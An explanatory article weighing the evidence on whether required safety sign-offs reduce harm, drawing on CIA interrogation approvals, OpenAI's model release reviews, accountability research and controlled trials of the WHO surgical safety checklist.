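# Do required safety sign-offs reduce harm? The evidence from interrogation, medicine, policing and AI releases

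## What a safety sign-off is and what would count as proof that it works

A safety sign-off is an approval that a named person or body must give before a risky operation may go ahead. Organisations that adopt one usually expect it to reduce harm. Researchers can test this, but the answer depends a good deal on what they count.

In January 2003, for example, the director of the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA), George Tenet, issued *Guidelines on Interrogations Conducted Pursuant to the Presidential Memorandum of Notification* (2003). The guidelines separated "standard" techniques for questioning detainees from "enhanced" ones, which put greater physical or psychological pressure on the person. An interrogation team could use an enhanced technique only with prior written approval from the director of the agency's Counterterrorist Center, and the head of the centre's legal group had to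 agree.

The other example is the release of an AI model. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, tests each of its most capable new models for dangerous abilities before release. Staff send the results to the Safety Advisory Group, made up of company leaders, which recommends what to do next. This kind of approval is a release review, the sign-off an AI developer requires before it makes a model available inside or outside the company. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported in August 2026 that the company was rewriting the framework. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) described one safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it reaches the public.

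### The parts of a sign-off

The two procedures have little in common in their subject, but the same six questions describe both.

| Part | Interrogation plan | AI model release |
|---|---|---|
| Who proposes? | The interrogation team | The staff preparing the model for release |
| What do they submit? | A plan for using particular techniques on a particular detainee | A report on what the model can do and, where it has dangerous abilities, a report on the safeguards and the remaining risk |
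| Who reviews? | The director of the Counterterrorist Center and the head of its legal group | The Safety Advisory Group |
| Against what standard? | A list of permissible techniques, and conditions that the centre's director must find to hold | Whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
| Who may override? | The centre's director decides, but needs the lawyer's concurrence | The chief executive, or someone he designates, decides and may act without the group; the board may reverse the decision |
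| What happens after approval? | Staff record which techniques the team used, for how long, and who was present | The company publishes test results for major releases, and re-examines safeguards if evidence suggests they are failing |

Two of these parts affect what a test of the sign-off should measure. One is the standard. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage of hundreds of billions of dollars. A model could meet that standard and still help someone commit fraud. The fraud would not show that the reviewers had applied the standard badly, because this review does not aim to prevent fraud.

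The other is the override, a decision to go ahead against the reviewers' advice. The reviewers in the interrogation example can refuse, but OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group only advises, and the chief executive decides. Outsiders therefore cannot infer from a model's release that the group thought it safe.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

People who say a sign-off "works" may mean that staff got approval before every operation that needed it, that reviewers stopped the dangerous plans and passed the safe ones, or that the sign-off reduced harm.

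None of these claims guarantees the next. Staff can obtain every approval on time from reviewers who cannot tell which plans are dangerous. Reviewers can recognise the danger but be overruled by a superior. They can also correctly block a dangerous plan but prevent no harm, because staff would have dropped it the following week anyway. Even the first claim, that staff obtain the required approvals, needs checking. The CIA Office of the Inspector General's *Counterterrorism Detention and Interrogation Activities* (2004) listed mock executions and the use of a power drill among acts that were apparently unauthorised.

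Checking whether staff followed the procedure and checking whether reviewers judge well also require different evidence. Signatures and dates mostly settle the first question. For the second, an investigator needs some independent knowledge of which plans were harmful. A seeded-fault test provides this because the investigator puts known defects into the material under review and counts how many the reviewers find. This count estimates their detection rate, the share of harmful plans they recognise as harmful. The investigator also needs to measure the share of harmless plans they wrongly reject, since a reviewer who rejects everything has a detection rate of 100 per cent.

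A process measure counts how often people followed the procedure, such as the share of plans approved in time. An outcome measure counts the harm the procedure is meant to prevent, such as injuries, deaths or wrongful arrests. Organisations tend to report process measures because they already have the figures, while harm may appear late, somewhere else, or in a form nobody records.

Some useful measures lie in between. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Hierarchy of Controls* advises employers to check regularly whether their precautions reduce workers' exposure to a hazard. When exposure to a toxic solvent is well known to cause illness, a fall in exposure is good evidence that the precautions reduce harm. For a sign-off, the nearest equivalent is the number of dangerous operations that still go ahead. OpenAI's framework requires staff to choose a similar measure of how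 well each technical safeguard works, and a level it must reach. One suggested measure is how long the company takes to fix a newly discovered jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its restrictions. The framework sets no comparable measure for the Safety Advisory Group's judgments.

### The counterfactual

A test needs both a good outcome measure and an estimate of what would have happened to the same operations without the sign-off.

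Suppose an agency carries out 1,000 risky operations a year, and 20 of them end in a serious injury. It then introduces a required sign-off before each operation. Over the next year, reviewers examine all 1,000 plans that teams submit and reject 50. Because the reviewers cannot tell dangerous plans from safe ones, the rejected plans include only one that would have led to an injury, the average for a random draw of 50. The teams submit 50 replacements that are as risky as the other plans, and the reviewers approve them all. The agency again carries out 1,000 operations, with 19 injuries from the original plans and one from the replacements. It can report 100 per cent compliance and cite the 50 rejections as proof of rigour, but there are still 20 injuries a year.

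In this example, the "before" figure is the right comparison because nothing else changed, but usually something does. Suppose injuries fell to 12 in the year of the sign-off, but better equipment would have brought them down to 12 anyway. The sign-off again achieved nothing, though the yearly totals would make it look like a success. Or suppose injuries rose to 25 in a year when more dangerous work would otherwise have caused 40. The sign-off then prevented 15 injuries, even though the agency's record got worse.

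Written out, the effect is

*effect = H₀ − H₁*

where H₁ is the harm that occurs with the sign-off and H₀ is the harm that would have occurred without it. H₁ should include any harm the sign-off itself causes, for instance by delaying an urgent operation. Good records can supply H₁. Nobody can observe H₀, because the same operations cannot take place both with and without the approval. Researchers have to estimate it from something similar: units that do not have the sign-off yet, a neighbouring region with different rules, or the trend before the rules changed. Much of the disagreement about whether a study proves anything comes down to whether that substitute was similar enough.

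The idea is already familiar to AI developers. OpenAI places a model at its "High" level for biological and chemical risk if it gives novices "meaningful counterfactual assistance" in creating a known threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. Containing dangerous information is not enough to put a model at that level. A release review can also be judged by what it adds. Even a thoroughly documented review adds nothing to safety if the developers would have installed the same safeguards and released the model on the same day without it.

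### Three ways to lack proof

"There is no evidence that it works" can describe three quite different situations.

A sign-off is unproven if nobody has tested it adequately. There may be no studies, or only studies that count approvals, or only a comparison of two years between which many other things changed. In each case, we know almost nothing about whether the sign-off reduces or increases harm.

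"Tested and no effect found" means that someone made a fair comparison and could not distinguish the difference from chance. The larger the study, the more this tells us. In a trial with 1,000 operations under a sign-off and 1,000 without, and 20 injuries in each group, the best estimate of the effect would be zero. But the 95 per cent confidence interval (roughly, the range of effects that fit the data reasonably well) would run from a fall in injuries of almost half to a rise of more than four-fifths. A sign-off that prevented a third of all injuries could easily produce this result.

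If each group instead had 100,000 operations and 2,000 injuries, the estimate would still be zero, but the interval would shrink to about 6 per cent either way. That would rule out a one-fifth reduction in injuries, if that was what the organisation had hoped for. A sign-off should count as "shown not to work" only if the study tested it in actual use and was precise enough to rule out any benefit large enough to matter. If half the staff ignored the new rule, a null result may show only that the organisation introduced it badly. The finding also applies only to the version and setting tested; a check that achieves nothing in one hospital might do better where reviewers have more time or authority.

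Critics of a procedure sometimes treat the absence of a trial as if a trial had shown that the procedure doesn't work, and defenders sometimes treat a small trial that found no effect as if it had produced no evidence.

### Where a sign-off stands among other precautions

Where direct tests are lacking, safety specialists often rely on a general ranking called the hierarchy of controls. The CDC's version has five levels. Elimination ranks first and means removing the hazard, for example by changing a process so that it no longer uses a toxic chemical. Substitution, such as replacing solvent-based printing inks with plant-based ones, is second. Engineering controls are third and use barriers, ventilation and other physical changes to keep the hazard away from people. Administrative controls are fourth and cover work practices such as training, job rotation and limits on access to dangerous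 areas. Personal protective equipment, such as gloves and respirators, is last.

The levels are in this order because the upper three work without much human effort, while the lower two need workers and supervisors to do the right thing every day. WorkSafe Victoria, the Australian state's safety regulator, gives much the same reason in *The hierarchy of control*. It wants employers to use the bottom two levels only as a last resort, as a stopgap, or to strengthen a better control.

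An ordinary sign-off is an administrative control, the fourth of five levels in the hierarchy of controls. It leaves the hazard in place and relies on people to describe the plan honestly, read it carefully and respect the answer. An agency starting at the top of the hierarchy would first consider doing without the dangerous interrogation techniques. AI developers also have options above sign-off. OpenAI said in November 2026 that it believed its most capable models should be trained without live internet access. That is an engineering control, and it does not depend on a reviewer's judgment about a particular model.

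The categories are less distinct than the list suggests. In *Learning from high risk industries may not be straightforward*, Liberati, Peerally and Dixon-Woods (2018) classified 42 precautions that clinical teams in four British hospitals had planned after looking for hazards in their own work. One was prescribing software that required a pharmacist to check a prescription before its release. This is a sign-off, but they counted it as an engineering control. The software makes the check harder to skip, though it doesn't make the pharmacist's judgment more reliable. A sign-off, itself an administrative step, can also lead to a control higher on the list if the reviewer refuses a plan or demands a physical barrier.

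A more basic reason for caution is that the hierarchy ranks precautions by their *presumed* effectiveness, as Liberati and colleagues point out. By its standards the hospital teams had done poorly, because 35 of their 42 precautions were administrative, six were engineering controls and one was a substitution. The researchers doubted that this made the 35 weak. The hierarchy ranks a lecture and a realistic team simulation equally, because both count as "training". It also ignores whether a precaution fits the hazard, and whether senior staff support it enough for it to last. If people make a mistake because they do not know a procedure, teaching them may do more good than new equipment.

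These are good reasons not to dismiss a sign-off because of its rank, but they don't show that sign-offs work, since the study classified the hospitals' precautions and did not measure whether patients came to less harm. The hierarchy seems most useful as a prompt to look for a stronger precaution before settling for an approval form, but how much harm the form prevents has to be measured.

### The kinds of evidence available

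Medicine offers the most direct measurements, because hospitals can run controlled trials. Some trials randomly assign patients or wards to get a check. Others introduce the check to groups in random order and use the later groups as controls. Both designs give a credible estimate of H₀, but only for medical checks, not for interrogations or AI models. Researchers in policing, the courts and vehicle safety more often rely on natural experiments, where a rule change made for other reasons lets them compare similar groups or periods. These studies can cover very large numbers of real cases, but something else may have changed at the same time as the rule.

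Comparisons of interrogation safeguards between countries deal more directly with deliberate abuse, but countries differ in many ways besides their safeguards. Experiments with volunteers avoid that problem but lose much of the realism. The CIA's records can show in detail how an approval chain worked and where it broke down, but not how many detainees would have suffered without it. The evidence on AI releases consists of developers' rules, surveys of experts, and reports of models that companies held back or that later caused trouble. It can show what a review caught or missed in a particular case, but cannot by itself establish the rate of harm without a review. The worst harms that these reviews are meant to prevent are also too rare to count from year to year.

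## How a sign-off can prevent harm, and how it can fail to

A sign-off can reduce harm by stopping or improving a dangerous plan, by discouraging people from proposing one, or by leaving a record that makes them answerable for it.

In the simplest case, the reviewer sees the danger and stops the plan. The reviewer might also approve a plan only if it changes, for example by dropping one technique from an interrogation plan or adding a safeguard to an AI model. A required sign-off can also deter staff, who may never write down their worst ideas if they know that someone will read the plan. It also leaves a record, so if the operation goes wrong, investigators can see who asked for what and who agreed. People who expect this may take more care from the start.

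Investigators can count a board's refusals and requested changes, but not the plans that nobody dared to propose. A board that has never refused anything may therefore be useless, or it may have deterred every bad plan. A long list of refusals is ambiguous too. It may come from alert reviewers, or from staff who have stopped screening their own ideas because they now see that as the board's job.

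### A formula for the net effect

Displacement and the licensing effect can reduce the benefit of a sign-off. Displacement is harm that moves to a place, time or method the sign-off does not cover. For instance, if an AI company reviews only its public releases, staff may still use a refused model inside the company, where it can also cause harm. OpenAI describes separate reviews for internal use and public release, which make this less likely. The licensing effect is the extra risk people take because an approval makes an act seem safe or permitted. For example, a team might continue an operation that is going badly because it has headquarters' approval for the plan.

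The following formula puts these pieces together. It is an illustration, not a result from research.

*harm with the sign-off = harm without it × (1 + r) × (1 − s·a·(1 − d))*

- s is the detection rate, the share of harmful plans that reviewers recognise as harmful.
- a is the share of those detections that someone acts on, by refusing the plan or removing the danger.
- d is the share of the prevented harm that comes back through displacement.
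- r is the licensing effect, as a proportion of the harm. It is negative if the rule deters people on balance.

Suppose that s = 0.6, a = 0.5, d = 0.2 and r = 0.1, and that 100 injuries would have happened without the sign-off. Reviewers recognise the danger behind 60 of them. Managers act on half of those warnings, which would prevent 30 injuries, but six of the 30 happen anyway somewhere the rule doesn't cover. That leaves 76 injuries, and the licensing effect adds a tenth, bringing the total to 83.6. The sign-off has reduced harm by about 16 per cent, even though reviewers recognised the danger behind 60 per cent of the injuries.

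With the other values fixed, a licensing effect of about 0.32 would cancel the benefit, since 76 × 1.32 is roughly 100. The table shows how the total changes when one value is varied at a time.

| Change | Effect on harm |
|---|---|
| None (s = 0.6, a = 0.5, d = 0.2, r = 0.1) | Falls 16% |
| Reviewers recognise every harmful plan (s = 1) | Falls 34% |
| Managers act on every warning (a = 1) | Falls 43% |
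| No harm moves elsewhere (d = 0) | Falls 23% |
| The rule deters instead of licensing (r = −0.1) | Falls 32% |
| Reviewers recognise one harmful plan in ten (s = 0.1) | Rises 6% |

With these numbers, an organisation would gain more from heeding its reviewers than from making them infallible. In the last row, every warning the reviewers gave was correct, but the sign-off still made things worse because the approval encouraged more risk than the reviewers removed.

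Real values for the four quantities are hard to find, and estimating them requires separate methods. The quantities also affect one another. A stricter reviewer may deter more harmful plans but also lead people to hide more of them from review. The formula treats all harmful plans as equally harmful, and it leaves out the damage that wrong refusals and long delays can do.

Even the sign of r is uncertain. *Safety clutter* (2026), a study of American building sites by Raheemy, Hallowell and colleagues, cites earlier work suggesting that paperwork can create a false sense of security where the real precautions are missing, which would make r positive. In an experiment by Pitesa and Thau, described in *Balancing Fairness and Efficiency*, volunteers made simulated investment decisions on someone else's behalf. Those who expected to explain how they had decided made fewer selfish choices, apparently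 because they felt less free to act as they liked. A sign-off also makes people explain themselves, so it might deter them in the same way, which would make r negative, though a simulated investment is very different from an interrogation.

### Why a second reviewer may add little

Organisations that worry about missed dangers often add another signature. If two reviewers each miss 40 per cent of harmful plans, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss 16 per cent of those plans (0.4 × 0.4). In the formula, adding the second reviewer raises s from 0.6 to 0.84 and increases the reduction in harm from 16 to 27 per cent.

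But reviewers' mistakes are rarely independent. Two people with the same training who read the same document tend to overlook the same things, and neither can see a danger that the proposing team left out of the plan. The plans that the first reviewer misses are also harder to catch. If the second reviewer catches only a tenth of what the first missed, 36 per cent (0.4 × 0.9) still gets through. Harm then falls by 18 per cent, barely more than with one reviewer.

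Adding a second reviewer can even increase the share of problems missed, because a first reviewer who knows that a colleague will look again may read less carefully. If the first reviewer then misses 50 per cent of problems instead of 40, and the second still catches a tenth of those, the pair miss 45 per cent, which is more than one careful reviewer would have missed alone.

In *Structuring Accountability Systems in Organizations*, a chapter on intelligence agencies, the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers give two reasons why checks by colleagues fail: the reviewers are too alike in outlook, or someone more senior has intimidated them. Hiring a reviewer from another discipline might help with the first problem, but it would do nothing for the second if both reviewers answer to the manager who wants the plan approved. Hospitals have run controlled trials to test how much a second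 check adds.

### When the procedure and the work separate

The formula assumes that the team carries out the plan that was reviewed. Sociologists have long doubted this. They use the term "decoupling" when an organisation's actual work departs from its formal procedures. In the classic account, published in 1977, John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued that organisations adopt many procedures because regulators, customers and the public expect a properly run organisation to have them. Following these procedures exactly could interfere with the work, so staff keep them up for outsiders and do the work in other ways.

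A decoupled sign-off can have perfect paperwork. The team writes the plan in the form that reviewers like, the reviewers approve it, and the team does what it would have done anyway. Reviewers who never see the operation might still score well on a seeded-fault test, because they judge documents well.

Michael Power, a British professor of accounting, made a related argument about inspection in *The Audit Society* (1997). He observed that auditors often examine an organisation's own control systems instead of the work those systems are supposed to control. Such audits, which Power called rituals of verification, reassure outsiders but may give them little information about the work. A reviewer does much the same thing by confirming that the risk assessment is attached without asking whether it is right.

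In *Safety work versus the safety of work*, the workplace safety researchers Rae and Provan (2019) distinguish "safety work", activities whose main purpose is to manage safety, from "the safety of work", the actual prevention of injury. They argue that safety work is mainly a performance, and that helping to prevent injury is only part of its purpose. A sign-off is safety work by definition, but an outcome measure is needed to tell whether it also improves the safety of work.

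In *An ethnography of the safety professional's dilemma*, Provan, Rae and Dekker (2019) studied safety professionals at work. These professionals concentrated on administration, demonstrating safety to others and social tasks, and found it hard within their organisations to work on physical safety. They often could not name an objective for their work. Line managers' objectives also took priority over the safety professionals' advice. In the formula, that would be a low value of a, meaning that someone sees the danger but the operation goes ahead anyway.

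These theories explain how an organisation can report full compliance every year while its number of injuries stays the same. But they don't prove that ritual is useless, because a team that thinks the approval is only for show may still leave its worst idea out of a plan that headquarters will read.

### Safety clutter

Procedures that add nothing also tend to pile up. Safety clutter is activity done in the name of safety that adds nothing to the safety of the work. RMIT's *New Findings from SHINe*, from a research group at an Australian university, traces the term to a 2018 paper by Rae, Provan, Weber and Dekker. That paper named three sources of clutter:

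- duplication, when several activities serve the same function, as when two committees each require their own risk assessment of one plan;
- generalisation, when a rule spreads beyond the work it suits, so that office staff follow the protocols for high-risk field crews;
- over-specification, when a simple precaution grows into a detailed procedure.

The paper also described how safety requirements are easier to add than to remove. Accidents or outside pressure regularly prompt new ones, but people rarely get occasion to review the existing ones. Sign-offs seem especially prone to this. After a disaster, managers can show they have acted by adding a new approval. A manager who abolishes one saves some time that nobody will notice, and takes the blame if the next accident is the kind it covered.

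Later interviews are consistent with that account. RMIT interviewed contractors, clients, trade unions and regulators in Australian construction and reported that people often add to safety systems but rarely remove anything. Much of the clutter came from dealings between organisations, which suggests that a contractor can't always remove a form, because a client may require it.

Raheemy and colleagues have since made the most detailed attempt to recognise clutter on site. They held three day-long discussions with 29 construction safety specialists. One researcher also followed 26 people through full shifts on 11 active building sites, for about 200 hours in all. In an early trial on two sites, workers had struggled to discuss clutter in the abstract, so the researcher asked them what they were doing at that moment, what it was for and how long it took.

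The researchers sorted single features of an activity, such as a box on a form or an approval step, into 11 types. Most of the types cover useful activities done badly: too often, for the wrong people, or in a form that hides the important information. One supervisor described a crew hearing the same heat warning in three meetings in one day, for one task. Another participant spent more than 90 minutes each morning on overlapping forms, according to AIHS's summary of the study, *Construction safety clutter reduces effectiveness of safety systems, research finds*. The remaining types cover features that redesign would not fix, because they rest on a mistaken assumption or belong to work that nobody does any more.

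The same approval can therefore be clutter in one company and a real precaution in another. A permit is worth having if it makes a foreman and an engineer talk through a lift, but not if someone signs it in a site office after the lift has begun.

Clutter could cause harm as well as waste time, because filling in forms keeps people away from the site. The formula above does not include this effect. Serious injuries and deaths in North American construction have stopped falling despite decades of investment in safety systems, and Raheemy and colleagues suspect that clutter contributes by drawing attention away from the most dangerous work. But they write that a direct causal link needs more evidence, and they did not try to measure one. Injuries and deaths could also have stopped falling because something else got worse, even if the paperwork was useful.

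### What interviews and observation can show

A researcher who watches a crew work can learn things that injury statistics don't show, such as whether anyone reads the plan, whether the signature comes before or after the work starts, and whether a reviewer's objection changes anything. In *A manifesto for Reality-based Safety Science*, Rae, Provan and colleagues (2020) argue that safety researchers should make work, rather than accidents, their main object of study and concentrate on describing it.

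Descriptive studies like these can provide good evidence that a sign-off has failed at an early stage. If observers find that reviewers approve plans without reading them, we can conclude without a trial that those reviewers are not detecting danger. These studies are much weaker evidence about harm, because interviews can't be used to estimate what would have happened without the approval, and serious accidents are too rare for an observer to see many.

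The people doing the work also have difficulty knowing whether a sign-off prevents harm. Suppose that a permit prevents one death in every 10,000 jobs, and a foreman supervises 200 such jobs a year for 30 years. He will fill in 6,000 permits, and there is about a 55 per cent chance that none of them will prevent a death. He could then honestly tell an interviewer that the permit had never made any difference on his sites. An electrician told Raheemy and colleagues that none of his paperwork helped people stay safe. He can reliably describe the time and attention it took, but he can't know about the accidents that did not happen. The official who designed the form and is sure that it saves lives can't know about them either.

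### When having to justify a decision improves it

Psychologists have tested in experiments how people behave when they expect to have to explain themselves, a condition they call accountability. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large literature and asked when accountability reduces people's biases, when it has no effect and when it makes them worse. They also asked whether it changes how people think or only what they say they think.

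Experiments on whether accountability improves judgement have had mixed results. Tetlock and Mellers list some in which accountable people estimated probabilities more accurately (their 70 per cent predictions came true closer to 70 per cent of the time) and took more notice of evidence against their own view. In others, accountable people put more money into failing projects, let barely relevant details distract them, or avoided risk indiscriminately. Tetlock told Government Executive (2017) that most forms of accountability do not improve judgement. Accountability helps only when people expect to answer to an audience that they respect and whose views they do not know, and feel no pressure to defend something they have already said or done.

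People who know what their audience wants can offer it without thinking the question through, and people who have already committed to a position look for arguments to defend it. Only someone who is still undecided and cannot guess what the audience will like has much reason to think through every objection in advance.

An ordinary sign-off meets these conditions poorly. A team usually chooses its plan first and justifies it to the reviewer afterwards. It often knows the reviewer's standard too, because fair procedure requires publishing it. The CIA's 2003 guidelines, for example, listed the permissible techniques, so a team could see in advance what kind of request would be approved. An organisation could bring the reviewer in while the team is still comparing options, but keeping the standard secret would be harder and probably unwise.

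Studies closer to working life also give reason for caution. In *Do the Right Thing*, staff from several advertising agencies took part in a simulated meeting about an advertisement. Accountability could lead them to emphasise what the people they answered to would find acceptable rather than the most accurate information. *Testing Education and Accountability as Moderators of the Self-Interest Bias* reports an experiment in which accountability did not reduce people's tendency to judge moral character by their own interests.

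### Answering for the process or for the result

An organisation can hold people accountable for how they decided or for how things turned out. A surgeon is accountable for the process if she has to show that she went through the agreed checks before operating, and for the outcome if the hospital looks only at how many of her patients recover. Most sign-offs hold the team that submits the plan, and often the reviewer as well, accountable for the process.

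In older experiments, people mostly did better when they were judged on their methods rather than their results. Patil, Vieider and Tetlock (2014), in *Process Versus Outcome Accountability*, describe studies in which people who had to justify their methods searched for information more thoroughly and were less likely to stick with a failing investment. One proposed explanation is that people judged only on results feel anxious and think rigidly, while those judged on their methods know that a defensible procedure will protect them.

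But Patil and colleagues doubt that these results carry over to real organisations. In most of the experiments, participants did not know which methods their evaluators considered good, so they had to think of something they could defend to anybody. Employees usually do know, so they can follow the accepted method even when it is a poor one, and point to it when things go wrong. The experimenters may also have unintentionally treated the two groups differently. People accountable for their process typically expected an interview about their reasoning, which can feel like a sign of respect, while some of those accountable for results were simply paid for accuracy.

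Whether accountability improves judgement also depends on the task. *The Effects of Process and Outcome Accountability on Judgment Process and Performance* (De Langhe, van Osselaer and Wierenga, 2011) reports three experiments in which answering for process improved people's judgement on simple tasks, where they could weigh each piece of information separately, but not on complex tasks, where they had to read the pieces in combination.

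*The Effect of Outcome vs. Process Accountability-Focus on Performance* (2022) pooled nine laboratory experiments and found no clear overall difference in performance between people held accountable for their process and people held accountable for their results. Those accountable for process did better on the three simple tasks, by almost one standard deviation, while those accountable for results did better on the six complex tasks, by about half a standard deviation. If safety reviews followed the same pattern, requiring people to justify their method would help most with routine plans and least with novel ones, which may be the most dangerous.

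The pooled figures are shaky, however. Results varied widely even within each group of tasks. The paper gives a total of 1,080 participants, but the group sizes in its table add up to 1,362, and the table lists the same group sizes, 207 and 215, for two unrelated experiments. The pooled analysis also compared two kinds of accountability with each other, so it cannot show whether either is better than none.

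Judging people by results has its own problems, and Tetlock and Mellers describe several. People find ways to improve the measured result without improving what it is meant to measure. When division managers at the food company H. J. Heinz could earn a bonus only if profits rose on the previous year, they shifted the timing of shipments and paid for services before receiving them, which cost the company money. Results also depend on luck, especially when the harm is rare, so a careless reviewer can approve dangerous plans for years before one of them kills someone.

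Fear of blame can also change how many plans a reviewer refuses without making the reviewer better at telling harmful plans from harmless ones. Tetlock and Mellers illustrate this with three imaginary analysts who are equally good at recognising countries that are building nuclear weapons. The analysts differ only in how much evidence they want before raising the alarm, so the one who wants the least misses the fewest weapons programmes but accuses the most innocent countries. A safety reviewer who is punished for every approved disaster, but never for wrongly refusing a plan, has good reason to behave like that analyst. The reviewer will catch more harmful plans and also block more harmless ones.

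It is also hard to tell whether a refusal prevented harm. Tetlock and Mellers point out that a sound warning can look wrong afterwards because someone acted on it. A reviewer who stops a plan that would have killed people sees the same result as one who stops a harmless plan, which is no deaths and an annoyed team.

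## Controlled trials of second checks and surgical checklists

Hospitals perform many operations and routinely record the results, so researchers can compare how much harm patients suffer with and without a required check. The most studied check is the Surgical Safety Checklist, which the World Health Organization (WHO) introduced in 2008.

### The three pauses

The surgical team stops three times and goes through the list aloud:

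- "Sign in" comes before the anaesthetic. At least a nurse and an anaesthetist confirm the patient's identity, the operation and its site, the patient's consent and any known allergies. They also check that the team is ready for heavy bleeding or breathing problems.
- "Time out" comes just before the first cut. Everyone in the room gives their name and role, and the team confirms again that it has the right patient and the right operation. The surgeon, anaesthetist and nurses each say what might go wrong. They also confirm that the patient has had any necessary antibiotics within the past hour.
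- "Sign out" comes before the patient leaves the room. A nurse confirms that the team has counted the needles and sponges and labelled any specimen, and the team discusses the patient's recovery.

Most of the checklist's 19 items guard against slips, such as a forgotten antibiotic or an operation on the wrong side of the body. The surgical team checks its own readiness, and nobody from outside decides whether the operation is a good idea, so the checklist is not quite the same kind of sign-off as a headquarters approval. But many hospitals require it before a dangerous act, and researchers have measured the harm that followed across hundreds of thousands of operations.

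### Three studies with different results

The surgical checklist became famous because of *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality* (Haynes, Weiser and colleagues, 2009). The study covered eight hospitals, in Toronto, Seattle, London, Auckland, New Delhi, Manila, Amman and the Tanzanian town of Ifakara. The researchers followed 3,733 patients who had surgery other than heart surgery before the hospitals introduced the checklist, and another 3,955 afterwards. The share of patients with a major complication fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent, and the share who died in hospital fell from 1.5 to 0.8 per cent.

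Many hospitals adopted the checklist soon afterwards, and the Canadian province of Ontario required its hospitals to publish how often they used one. Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues (2014), in *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada*, compared more than 215,000 operations at 101 hospitals in the three months before and the three months after each hospital adopted a checklist. The death rate fell only from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and the complication rate from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

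Neither study assigned the checklist at random. *Effect of the World Health Organization Checklist on Patient Outcomes* (Haugen, Søfteland and colleagues, 2015) reported a staggered rollout across five surgical specialties at two Norwegian hospitals. The researchers drew lots for the order in which the specialties would start, and those still waiting served as controls. Complications followed 19.9 per cent of operations before the checklist was introduced and 12.4 per cent afterwards.

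In the table, an odds ratio below 1 means the harm was less likely with the checklist. Because these harms are rare, an odds ratio of 0.91 means a risk about 9 per cent lower.

| Study | Operations before and after | Complications (95% interval) | Deaths (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haynes and colleagues, eight hospitals | 3,733 and 3,955 | Down 4.0 percentage points (about 2.7 to 5.3) | Down 0.7 points (about 0.2 to 1.2) |
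| Urbach and colleagues, Ontario | 109,341 and 106,370 | Odds ratio 0.97 (0.90 to 1.03) | Odds ratio 0.91 (0.80 to 1.03) |
| Haugen and colleagues, Norway | 2,212 and 3,083 | Down 7.5 points (5.5 to 9.5) | Down 0.5 points (from a rise of 0.2 to a fall of 1.3) |

Haynes and colleagues published no intervals, so those in the first row come from a simple calculation using their percentages. That calculation treats every patient as independent, which makes the intervals somewhat too narrow. The Norwegian death figures exclude operations in which the team skipped part of the checklist.

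In relative terms, complications fell by 36 per cent in the eight hospitals and by 38 per cent in Norway, but by 1 per cent in Ontario.

### Could chance explain the difference?

The Ontario study was easily large enough to detect an effect the size of the one in the eight hospitals. Its confidence intervals make it unlikely that the checklist cut deaths in Ontario by more than a fifth, or complications by more than a tenth.

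The study is good evidence against a dramatic effect on deaths, but it could have missed a smaller, worthwhile one. If the checklist caused the fall in deaths from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent, it would prevent about 250 deaths a year in Ontario, where surgeons perform roughly 425,000 operations annually. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall of that size, researchers would need almost 300,000 operations in each period, nearly three times as many as they had.

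Differences in the type of surgery explain little of the gap. About 60 per cent of the Ontario patients went home the same day, compared with about 10 per cent in the eight hospitals, so Ontario had less harm to prevent. But among Ontario patients who stayed in hospital, the death rate before the checklist was 1.71 per cent, slightly higher than in the eight hospitals. With the checklist, it fell to 1.58 per cent, a drop of about 8 per cent.

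The two studies also counted complications differently. In the eight hospitals, trained data collectors followed patients and checked their charts, while Urbach and colleagues used administrative records, which miss some complications. Those omissions could have hidden an improvement in complications, but they are much less of a problem for deaths.

### Was surgery getting safer anyway?

Surgery has tended to become safer over time, which might explain some of the fall in the eight hospitals. The trend can't explain the Ontario result, because a general improvement would have made the checklist look better there too.

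Haynes and colleagues tried to limit the problem by finishing within a year. They also pointed out that a large American register of surgical results had shown no substantial change during 2007. A 36 per cent fall is too large to be an ordinary year's progress, but staff may have taken more care because they knew researchers were studying them. The researchers found that the result did not depend on whether a data collector was in the operating room. This only partly rules out that explanation, since staff knew about the study even when nobody was watching.

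The Norwegian design controls for time trends better, because some specialties were using the checklist while others were not. After the researchers adjusted for the date and type of patient, the odds of a complication were still about twice as high without the checklist (odds ratio 2.01, interval 1.40 to 2.88). That estimate covers only operations in which the team used the whole list.

But randomisation gave the trial only weak control, because the researchers randomised five specialties rather than 5,295 individual operations, and chance does not balance five groups well. Orthopaedic operations made up 33 per cent of operations before the checklist and 55 per cent of those in which the team later used all of it. Orthopaedic patients had far fewer complications than heart and chest patients, so the overall complication rate would have fallen somewhat even if the checklist had no effect.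 The researchers adjusted for specialty, but their analysis did not allow for the similarity of patients within a specialty, so the confidence intervals are too narrow. *Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved*, a 2016 review of 25 checklist studies, makes a similar criticism of the mix of patients.

The same review describes a trial that randomised 700 individual patients at a hospital in India. Deaths, bleeding and wound problems were less common with the checklist, but the total complication rate did not change. The surgical teams knew which patients were in which group, and habits learned from the checklist may have carried over to the care of patients in the other group.

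Scotland has a much longer record. *The Role of WHO Surgical Checklists in Reducing Postoperative Adverse Outcomes*, a 2024 review, describes a study by Ramsay and colleagues of hospital admissions between 2000 and 2014. Surgical mortality fell by 0.003 percentage points a year before Scottish hospitals adopted the checklist, 0.069 points a year during adoption and 0.019 points a year afterwards. Patients who did not have surgery showed no similar improvement, so a general improvement in Scottish hospitals is a less likely explanation. But hospitals adopted the checklist as part of a national safety programme, and another part of that programme may have caused the improvement.

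### Did teams use the checklist properly?

After June 2010, Ontario hospitals always reported using the checklist in at least 98 per cent of operations. A nurse or other coordinator at the hospital usually recorded whether the team had completed the list. In an editorial on the study, Lucian Leape of the Harvard School of Public Health doubted that hospitals were using the checklist that consistently (The Hospitalist, *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*). If teams were rushing through the items or ticking them afterwards, the study would provide little evidence about the effect of a checklist used as intended.

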